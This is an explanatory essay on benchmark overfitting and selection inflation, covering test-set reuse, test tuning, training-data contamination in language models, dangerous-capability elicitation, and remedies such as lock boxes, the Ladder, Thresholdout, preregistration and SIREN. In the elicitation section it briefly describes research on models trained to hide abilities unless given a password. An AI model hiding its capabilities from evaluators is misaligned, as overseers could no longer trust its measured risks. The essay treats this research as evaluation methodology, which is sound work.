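CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs for comparing image classifiers. Researchers often tuned their classifiers on the same images that produced the published score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues used the original image sources and labelling instructions to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They tested a decade's worth of models, and every one scored lower on the new images than on the original ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

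They divided the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the selection inflation the whole field has built up by tuning on the old images. The distribution gap appears if the new images are harder than the old ones despite efforts to match them. Sampling error was only about one point either way.

The first two parts can't be told apart for a single model. But newer models dropped less than older ones, whereas adaptivity should have made them drop further, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the old images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the deep-network era fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

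The smaller drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with 98.4% accuracy makes few mistakes. However, a uniform increase in difficulty explains both results. If image difficulty follows a normal distribution, making every image 0.45 standard deviations harder would lower accuracy from 98.4% to about 95.5% and from 85.6% to about 73%. Adaptivity then isn't needed to explain any extra drop in the newer model. It could still account for part of the drop if its effect were the same size in every model, but that wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

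Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which produces the scores contestants see, and a private part, which decides the winner. A random split leaves no distribution gap between the two parts. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Among the top 10% of entries, where they expected it to be worst, the public score typically exceeded the private one by less than one point. In one competition with 24,532 entries, the excess was about one point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

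Kaggle contestants have a good reason not to trust the public score, since the private score determines the prizes. A company that publishes its own benchmark results usually faces no second test, so the Kaggle results may understate how inflated company scores are.

### Similar models and large test sets

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains part of this resilience. It compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if they had made mistakes independently. Models from an automated search on CIFAR-10 agreed on more than 97%. Because the models agree so often, picking the best one adds little inflation, as with similar prompts.

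The size of the test set affects the inflation more than agreement between the classifiers does. By the formula for the best of *K* configurations, selecting the best of 66 equally good classifiers with 85% agreement would inflate the top score by 0.3 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With 62% agreement, the inflation would be about 0.5 points. On 500 images, it would be 2.9 points even with 85% agreement.

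These figures assume that nobody used earlier scores to design later models, which isn't true of ImageNet. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) compares the reuse of test sets to the garden of forking paths and sets a limit on the damage that holds even when earlier scores influence later models. The paper imagines an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and knows nothing discovered since, then counts the bits in the instructions this expert would need to reproduce a given model. Instructions of *k* bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ models, so short instructions can't carry much information about *N* test images. The gap between test error and true error is at most roughly √(k/N).

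For ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet classifier, one way of counting gives 426 bits. Its measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. The calculation puts its true error below 7.39% with 95% probability, which is a worst case rather than an estimate of the actual error. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the same 426 bits would guarantee only that a model with a measured error of 20% has a true error below about 70%.

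The reassuring history therefore may not hold for current benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, but SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that in 2024 the ARC Prize organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. By then they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

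### Deliberate tuning on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They note that tuning on the test set is common even though textbooks forbid it. For example, PyTorch's official ImageNet code keeps the version of a model that scores best on the same images used to report its accuracy.

They used five benchmarks and eight types of model on each. For every type of model, they repeated the following experiment 30 times.

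1. Split the data at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, with the last two of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Find the combination with the highest validation accuracy, λ_val, and the one with the highest test accuracy, λ_test.
4. Compare the two winners on the test set.

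This required 36,000 trained models. The gap in step 4 is:

Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test)

Here A is a model's accuracy on the test set, D_test. The difference in A between the test winner and the validation winner is, on average, a good estimate of selection inflation. The validation and test sets are alike, so neither winner is better on average, and selection did not inflate the validation winner's test score.

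| Benchmark | Test cases | Average gap for each type of model (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 48% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 20% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 41% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 26% |

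In nearly all the runs without a gap, the same combination won on both sets. When one combination is clearly the best, tuning on the test set selects it too, so doing so does not inflate the score.

Fregonara and colleagues also retested the CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the advantage from test tuning disappeared. Even the validation-tuned models were nearly 8 points less accurate on the new images than on the original test images. Nobody had tuned these models' settings on the original test images, so the drop supports the view that the new images are harder.

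Tuning preprocessing on test scores hardly affected the rankings. The order of the eight models stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, MRPC and CoLA, two adjacent models swapped places, but their scores were at most 0.3 points apart. The top model was the same on all five.

The paper's finding of statistically significant overfitting in all 40 model-benchmark pairs is less convincing. The gap can never be negative, because λ_test is by definition the preprocessing combination with the highest test score. A test of whether the gap tends to be above zero was therefore almost certain to give a significant result.

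The paper also calls the gap small because it was below the standard deviation between repeated runs in 35 of the 40 combinations. But unlike variation between runs, selection inflation doesn't average out over many studies. On MRPC the average gap was about 1.3 points, while the top two models were 0.27 points apart.

### What the experiment leaves out

Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that they drew all 30 combinations at random, whereas people and search programs use earlier scores to decide what to try next. They cite evidence that one such method, Bayesian optimisation, can substantially overfit a validation set.

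Thirty combinations is also a small number for an automated search. In a follow-up on MNIST-1D, the researchers tried 100 combinations, and the share of runs without a gap stayed about the same, at 53% compared with 57%. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 cases to 10,000, which makes it more likely that the same combination scores best on both sets. The result is therefore weak evidence of how trying 100 combinations would affect the gap on a small benchmark.

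The rankings come from averages over 30 runs, while a leaderboard often shows a single run. On MRPC, the accuracy of a single run varied by about 1.3 points, enough to reverse the top two models under either method of tuning. The experiment is good evidence that tuning all models equally on the test set doesn't systematically favour some over others, but it doesn't make a leaderboard reliable when its top entries are close.

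Finally, each gap reflects one search by one team. Inflation can build up when many groups reuse the same test set and copy one another's successful ideas. Recht and colleagues' results suggest that this did little harm on two large image benchmarks, but the same may not be true of 89 agent tasks.

### Fresh questions for language models

Language models add another difficulty, because the test questions may have been in their training data. A model that has memorised answers can do worse on fresh questions even if nobody tuned a prompt or harness. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes MMLU-CF, a version of the MMLU benchmark rebuilt to exclude questions that models may have seen. Scores fell and, unlike on the rebuilt ImageNet, the rankings changed. This could happen if some models had seen far more of the old questions than others.

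*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes between training on test items and optimising a model for a type of benchmark without seeing its items. The study repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 existing programming tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points suggest that the models had adapted to the original tasks. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so the drops don't measure adaptation directly. The two models' ranking did not change.

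Other results point more clearly to memorisation. One task was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. It mentioned hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

The study also tested base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. After answering a question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out other questions from the same test set, with answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It averaged 85.2% over 20 benchmarks, the highest of the four base models compared. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average dropped to 68.6%, the lowest of the four.

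The lower figure understates the model's real ability, since the model would surely have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. On HumanEval, for instance, the adjustment cut its score from 100% to 3.7%. The model's rank without leaks is therefore unknown. But the possible error, up to 16.6 points, is far larger than anything Fregonara and colleagues got from tuning settings.

A small amount of test data in the training set may be enough to distort a score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on data that included a test set of competition mathematics problems. According to its fitted curves, including the test set once improved performance beyond what unlimited computing power could achieve with uncontaminated data. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much bigger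 ones. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a widely used collection of training text and classified 27.7% of MMLU's items as contaminated, although a developer may filter such items out before training.

Comparing the gain from tuning on old and fresh questions is a better way to estimate how much tuning inflated the old score than looking at the drop in score alone, which can also come from memorised answers or harder fresh questions. If a tuned prompt beats the default by 6 points on the old questions and by 4 on the fresh ones, the 2-point difference is an estimate of the luck in the tuned gain. Memorisation and difficulty affect both prompts' scores, so their effects largely cancel within each gain, though less completely if one prompt is better at bringing out memorised answers.

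### Why brain recordings are more exposed

In the Kaggle study, Roelofs and colleagues list a brain-decoding contest, *Decoding the Human Brain*, among the exceptions with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Its test set contained 4,058 magnetic recordings of brain activity from only seven people. The organisers also split the data by person, so part of the gap reflects differences between people rather than overfitting.

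When a study has few participants, collecting more trials from each one removes only part of the inflation. For example, a study might compare 20 filter bands in ten volunteers. Assume that all the bands are equally good on average over the population, but that the difference between any two varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best band's score will then be about 1.7 points higher than it would be for new people, however many trials each volunteer contributes. Reducing this part of the inflation requires more people, because extra trials reduce only the noise within each person.

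EEG signals are also noisy, so predictions change more often from one setting to another. In Hou and colleagues' tests on two-class imagined movement, changing the preprocessing altered about one prediction in five, whereas the models in the CIFAR-10 search gave different predictions for fewer than 3% of images. Other research has also found inflated scores on small data sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a study that often found worse results on test data than on validation data, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer.

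A given amount of inflation also does more harm when accuracy is near chance. If a two-class decoder scores 56% and 3 of those points are luck, half of its apparent advantage over guessing is false. The same 3 points would barely change the conclusion for an image classifier at 95%. Many EEG studies test whether a signal contains any information, so a few points can decide the result.

### Scores and rankings

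A claim about an absolute score is off by the full amount of the inflation. If a company says its model solves 80% of a certain kind of problem, and 2 points come from a lucky choice of prompt, customers should expect 78%. The difference rarely matters if the company claims only that the model is good at such problems, but it matters more if the company claims the model has exceeded a human score of 79%.

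In a ranking where everyone tunes equally, much of the inflation cancels because it raises all the scores by similar amounts. On MRPC, though, test tuning added 1.0 to 1.2 points to the three best models and 1.4 to 1.6 to the three weakest, so the weaker models came a little closer to the leaders. Even when developers use the same benchmark, the cancellation depends on their trying similar numbers of settings.

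The damage is much greater when one model is tuned harder than the other. In Fregonara and colleagues' results for MRPC, deberta-v3-small beats roberta-base by 86.23% to 85.96% when both are tuned on validation data. If only roberta-base is tuned on the test set, it wins by 87.13% to 86.23%. The same unequal comparison would also put the second-placed model first on MNIST-1D and RTE.

Those reversals come from luck, but unequal tuning effort can also reverse a ranking. Fregonara and colleagues cite a study in which Brigato and others tuned three basic settings of an ordinary image classifier on validation data, after which it outperformed several specialised methods. The improvement was real, which suggests that some earlier papers had credited a new method with an advantage that came from tuning it more carefully than its rival.

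Language-model comparisons can go wrong in the same way. A developer might pick the best of 20 prompts for one model and give an equally good rival an average prompt. The first model can then gain a lead that mostly remains on new questions, even though the same effort might have helped the rival just as much. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test tuning, and their results make a good case for it, but readers also need to know how much tuning each model received.

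### Upper bounds on dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluators often have to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, so they need to know what a skilled and determined person could get the model to do. Searching for the best prompts, tools and harness, which is called capability elicitation, is the purpose of these tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* prioritises avoiding underestimates and covers trying every prompt technique that could improve performance. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also calls for prompt optimisation and whichever tools "will maximize its performance".

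Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt and 45% with the best of 20 harnesses. If 3 of those 45 points are luck, the best harness's true rate is 42%. Reporting 45% overstates that rate by 3 points, while reporting the plain-prompt score would understate it by 22. The understatement is far worse when the aim is to avoid missing a danger.

Even the 45% isn't an upper bound, because an attacker may find a twenty-first harness that works better. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly discovered hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. The paper tests elicitation methods on models trained to hide certain abilities unless the user gives a password. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which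 evaluators have done enough.

Selection inflation still matters if a high score triggers an expensive decision, such as delaying a release, because a few points gained by chance could push a model over the threshold. A lock box of separate tasks would remove this inflation without limiting the search. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns that evaluators can also overestimate a capability if they wrongly dismiss some failures as spurious.

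A developer that wants to release its model has the opposite incentive. It might stop searching as soon as the scores look safe, or look for faults in the harness only when the scores look alarming. Each choice may seem reasonable, but both tend to make the reported capability too low. Readers of a low-risk result should therefore look for evidence of how hard the evaluators tried. The review of safety frameworks recommends reporting such details, including how much computing power was used to fine-tune the model for the test and what resources the company assumes an attacker would have.

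## Safeguards and what each one fixes

A lock box (data set aside until tuning is finished) keeps lucky tuning choices from inflating a dangerous-capability score, but it can't show whether the evaluators searched hard enough. Other safeguards also correct specific faults, so evaluators need to know which fault they are trying to correct.

### Separate items for tuning and scoring

The most direct safeguard against selection inflation is the lock box, in which the team tunes on some items and scores the chosen configuration once on others. Holding out items does less harm in a language-model evaluation than in EEG decoding, where it also leaves fewer trials for training. A prompt evaluation involves no training, so the team loses only some precision, both in choosing the prompt and in the final score.

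As in EEG decoding, the protection ends if the team resumes tuning after seeing the result, and it is weaker if the two sets contain related items, such as several questions about one passage. Holding out a random half of a public benchmark also doesn't protect against memorised answers, because both halves are equally likely to be in the model's training data.

### Private test sets and the Ladder

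Keeping the questions private helps against memorisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme that does this in July 2026. According to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for testing on data that the agency keeps private.

Developers can still tune on private questions if they get a score for every attempt. Competition organisers usually limit how often people can submit, and sometimes round the scores. Rounding helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far finer than the standard error of up to 0.8 percentage points for a score on 4,000 hidden items.

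Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed releasing a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. In terms of accuracy, their algorithm works like this:

1. Store the best score released to the team so far.
2. Mark each new submission on the hidden items.
3. If it beats the stored score by more than a set margin, release the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and store it.
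4. Otherwise, show the stored score again.

In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. With 500 questions, the scores of two prompts that disagree on 10% of them would need to differ by more than 1.4 points, or about seven questions.

The Ladder works because a rejected submission reveals almost nothing about the hidden answers. The majority vote described earlier, which raised the accuracy of coin-toss answers to about 64% on 500 questions, needed a score for each of 100 sets of answers. The Ladder would usually release only two or three of those scores, leaving the vote very little to combine. Blum and Hardt tried this kind of attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Scores from Kaggle's method became more inflated as the number of submissions grew, while the Ladder's error was no larger than the luckiest random submission would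 produce by chance.

The Ladder limits adaptive overfitting, but the best score it releases is still the best of many noisy scores, so the remaining error is the ordinary winner's curse.

The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle did on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm in normal use, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because that competition had little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt also suggest that overfitting is often mild in practice because researchers who only check whether a new model is well ahead of the old one already do much the same thing as the Ladder.

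A team with several accounts can get around the algorithm, because each account has its own stored score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that enters 27 anonymous models can get around the algorithm in the same way if each model is treated as a separate competitor. Blum and Hardt suggest storing one score for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

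### The reusable holdout

The Ladder suits a competition, where only the best score matters. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm meant to let analysts check any result against the same held-out data many times. Analysts can work freely on the training data but can access the holdout set only through Thresholdout.

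For each query, the algorithm compares the average results on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it confirms only that. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted the training data, and the algorithm returns the holdout average with some random noise added. (The paper's introduction says it returns the training average, presumably by mistake, since the analyst already has that figure.) Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any single data point affects an answer. This prevents the analyst from learning about individual items and tuning to them.

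The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. But with only a few hundred questions, the method can't detect the amounts of inflation that usually matter. At 70% accuracy, the difference between a score on 300 tuning questions and one on 200 held-out questions has a standard error of 4.2 points. A threshold well below that would raise frequent false alarms, and a higher one would miss a 2-point inflation.

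### Registering the configuration in advance

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped analysis plan before collecting results. It removes forking paths in Gelman and Loken's original sense, because the analysis can no longer depend on the data. It also doesn't use up any benchmark items.

AI researchers seldom preregister their evaluations. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) is an exception. It tested two Llama models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions under a plan registered before data collection. The plan included numerical thresholds and a 5% limit on unreadable answers, and the paper reports no deviations from it.

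Registering a limit on unreadable answers is useful because the main drawback of preregistration is that it can lock a team into a bad configuration. If a token limit cuts off half the answers, following the plan produces a useless score. The plan can allow for this by stating which faults the team will repair and how it will look for them. That would also stop the team from investigating only when the score is low.

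Preregistration is weaker for benchmarks than for psychology experiments because the benchmark questions already exist. A psychologist usually has no data when registering an experiment, but an evaluator can try 20 prompts on a public benchmark, register the best one and then run it again. Even an honest evaluator may register a prompt that others found by tuning on the same questions. Preregistration is therefore most convincing with new questions, or at least with a model that nobody outside its developer could have tested.

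### Reporting every configuration

With a multiverse analysis, like the one by Kessler and colleagues, the team doesn't have to choose a single configuration, and readers can see how much the score depends on the settings. The highest score in the range is still a biased estimate because of the winner's curse, so the median, or the score from a configuration named in advance, is a better headline figure.

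Yorke's eight sets of judge instructions form a small multiverse, with total scores from 49.4 to 53.9. Yorke also reran each set unchanged, so readers can separate the effect of the instructions from variation between identical runs. The share of outcomes that changed was only 6.7 percentage points higher after switching to the accuracy-first instructions than the average after rerunning each of the two sets.

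The spread depends on which configurations the team considers reasonable, as the contrast between Parupudi's and Messing's results showed. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternatives in advance, which at least prevents a team from dropping the inconvenient ones afterwards.

Running every prompt on every question also takes a lot of compute. PromptEval estimates scores over many prompts by running only some of these combinations and filling in the rest with a statistical model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on mathematics questions with automatically tuned prompts. When it ran 5% of the combinations, its estimates for the best prompt were more than 8 points below their reference. When it ran 20%, the estimates were 1.5 to 1.9 points above the reference, about as high as those from the full set.

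### Averaging over prompts and judges

If a score is supposed to hold for any sensible prompt and judge, the team can average over several of each. This avoids choosing the configuration that scores best, and it also reduces the error that would remain with any single configuration. In Messing's formula for the variance of a score, differences between judges contribute σ²(judges)/*M*, where *M* is the number of judges. Adding items doesn't shrink this term or the prompt term.

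A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena matches, using the usual interval for a single judge with one prompt. The interval performed reasonably well with 100 matches per sample, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval around what that judge preferred under that prompt. An interval that allowed for differences between judges and prompts contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

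"True value" here means the average over the study's three judges and five prompts, so any single combination of judge and prompt would be off by some fixed amount. A rough calculation from the 78% suggests that this amount is typically about 1.4 percentage points. That is much smaller than the sampling error with 100 matches (nearly 5 points), but larger than the sampling error with 2,000 (1.1 points). With 10,000 matches, the usual interval would contain the true value only about half the time. It would still be fine for a claim about that particular judge and prompt.

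Averaging doesn't have to be very expensive. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, for nine times the cost. Using five prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by only about another 5%, for 120 times the original cost.

On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, the best plan was to use every available question before adding prompts. With a large budget, this plan had about half the error of using every question with one prompt. Spending the budget on running each question three times under the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan.

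Averaging scores across judges can't correct a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Averaging across prompts also gives the wrong figure for a product that ships with one prompt, since its customers will never use the others.

### Disclosure and official guidance

A team that has already tuned on the reported items can still let readers estimate the inflation by publishing the number of configurations tried, the number of items, and how often two configurations disagreed. Suppose a company discloses that its prompt was the best of 20 on the same 500 questions, and that any two prompts typically disagreed on 10% of them. The expected inflation is 1.9 points if the prompts were equally good, and less otherwise.

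An exact count of prompts matters less than knowing which questions the company used for tuning. The estimated inflation would be 1.2 points if the company had tried only five prompts and 2.5 points if it had tried 100. If it had tuned on other questions, the inflation would be zero for any number of prompts. Disclosure takes little effort, but people forget informal attempts, and the formula may underestimate the inflation when each new prompt builds on earlier scores.

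Official guidance emphasises documentation. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a public draft, NIST AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March.

*Best Practice* (2026), a July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network includes nine countries and the European Union. The document tells evaluators who refine a prompt or rubric to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It warns that searching for a model's best performance can lead to overfitting. Evaluators should also score all models with the same criteria and graders, it says, although prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model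 can do.

The same guidance recommends that evaluators compare automated marks with human judgments on a representative sample. This would help against one-sided correction, because the sample would include answers that the program marked right.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, evaluators should define which one they are reporting and disclose their assumptions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because estimates of generalised accuracy have to account for the choice of questions.

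Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. When they applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks, they often got narrower intervals than with simple averages. The summary doesn't cover tuning on the reported questions, and a mixed model wouldn't correct for it on its own. If someone fits the mixed model only to answers from the winning prompt, the interval may be narrower, but it will still centre on an inflated score.

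### SIREN

SIREN, the reporting protocol from Zhang and colleagues, begins after a search has finished. It requires evaluation items that the search didn't use.

1. Keep a shortlist of the prompts that the search produced, and freeze it.
2. Run every shortlisted prompt on all the evaluation items.
3. Split those items at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
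4. Apply the weights to the prompts' scores on the other half, and add up the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten different splits and average the ten figures.
6. Estimate how much each item contributed to the final figure, both through its marks and through its effect on the weights. Then randomly reweight the items 2,000 times to get a confidence interval.

The last step is a form of bootstrap. It works without rerunning the search, and when answers are repeatable, the splits can reuse the saved marks. It mainly requires enough separate items.

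The cleanest evidence for SIREN comes from a simulation with 500 items and 50 equally good configurations. The highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed the true value was too high. SIREN's intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They used random search or DSPy, a program that writes and tests prompts, and ran each search at four budgets. The table shows how often each reporting method matched the study's reference value on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

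| Questions and search method | Highest score agrees | SIREN agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |
| Total | 109 of 176 | 167 of 176 |

In one case, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with the default prompt and 21.4% with the best of six tuned prompts, an apparent gain of 1.8 points. SIREN gave 19.3%, an apparent loss.

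The main reason for this reversal is that SIREN, like the reference value, gave all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight, so it estimated the accuracy of a typical one. A developer who would use only the best prompt might well have been right to switch. Luck probably contributed less. With 1,251 questions, the top score among six equally good prompts would be only about 1.4 points too high on average, even if the prompts' errors were unrelated.

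The shared weighting also gives SIREN an advantage in the table. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target that matched its own rule, both were right in 165 of 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. That comparison may unfairly favor the highest score, because it treats the observed accuracies as the true accuracies. Together, these results show that a team has to say which prompt it will deploy before anyone can tell whether tuning helped.

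SIREN can give more weight to the top prompts, but its intervals become less reliable as the weighting approaches selecting only the top-scoring prompt. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, selecting only the top scorer reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to as low as 89.8%.

The interval also covers only the search that was run. A new search might produce a different shortlist. Measuring that variation requires rerunning the search, as full nested cross-validation does. On law questions with one model, the average over 20 complete searches was 32.4% under nested cross-validation and 32.7% under SIREN. This close agreement is encouraging, but one setting isn't enough to show that the two methods are interchangeable.

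### A protocol for 500 questions and 20 prompts

Suppose a team has 500 questions and 20 candidate prompts, including a default. It wants to choose a prompt and publish a score that is right on average.

1. Register the 20 prompts, the model version, the scoring rule and a limit on unreadable answers.
2. Assign 200 questions at random to tuning and 300 to the final test, keeping related questions together.
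3. Run all 20 prompts on the 200 tuning questions. Repair any faults in the scoring program now, after checking a sample of answers marked right as well as answers marked wrong.
4. Freeze the prompt with the highest score.
5. Run that prompt and the default once on the 300 test questions.
6. Publish both test scores, the difference between them and the standard errors. Add the range of scores from step 3, and state how many prompts the team tried on which questions.

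This takes 4,600 answers, compared with 10,000 for running every prompt on every question. The next table shows what the team gains and loses with different splits. It assumes an accuracy of about 70%, true differences between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise correlation of 0.9 used earlier. All figures are in percentage points.

| Questions for tuning / testing | Chosen prompt's real lead over the average prompt | Expected overstatement | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the gain over the default |
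|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 for both | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 / 400 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 200 / 300 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 300 / 200 | 1.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 400 / 100 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The 200/300 split widens the 95% margin of error from about ±4 points to about ±5. Choosing the prompt on fewer questions also lowers real accuracy by 0.3 points. If the default is an average prompt, the expected gain of 1.3 points is barely larger than its standard error. The team would need about 1,000 test questions for the gain to be twice its standard error.

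In this example, holding out questions increases the typical error of a single score from about 2.2 points to 2.6, because the prompts are so similar that selection adds little inflation. A team could reasonably use all 500 questions both to choose the prompt and to report the score, and disclose the expected overstatement. The split is a much better choice when prompts behave very differently. If their noise were independent, the overstatement without a split would be 3.4 points. Even a small overstatement matters to someone who averages many published scores, because averaging doesn't cancel it out.

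The team can also recover most of the lost precision by collecting all 10,000 answers and using nested cross-validation with five parts of 100 questions. This needs only the saved marks, because choosing a prompt involves no training. The standard error returns to about 2 points, and the estimate is about 0.1 points too low because each choice uses 400 questions instead of 500.

This is safe only if the team wrote all 20 prompts before seeing any results on these questions. Otherwise, the team needs questions that nobody has used.
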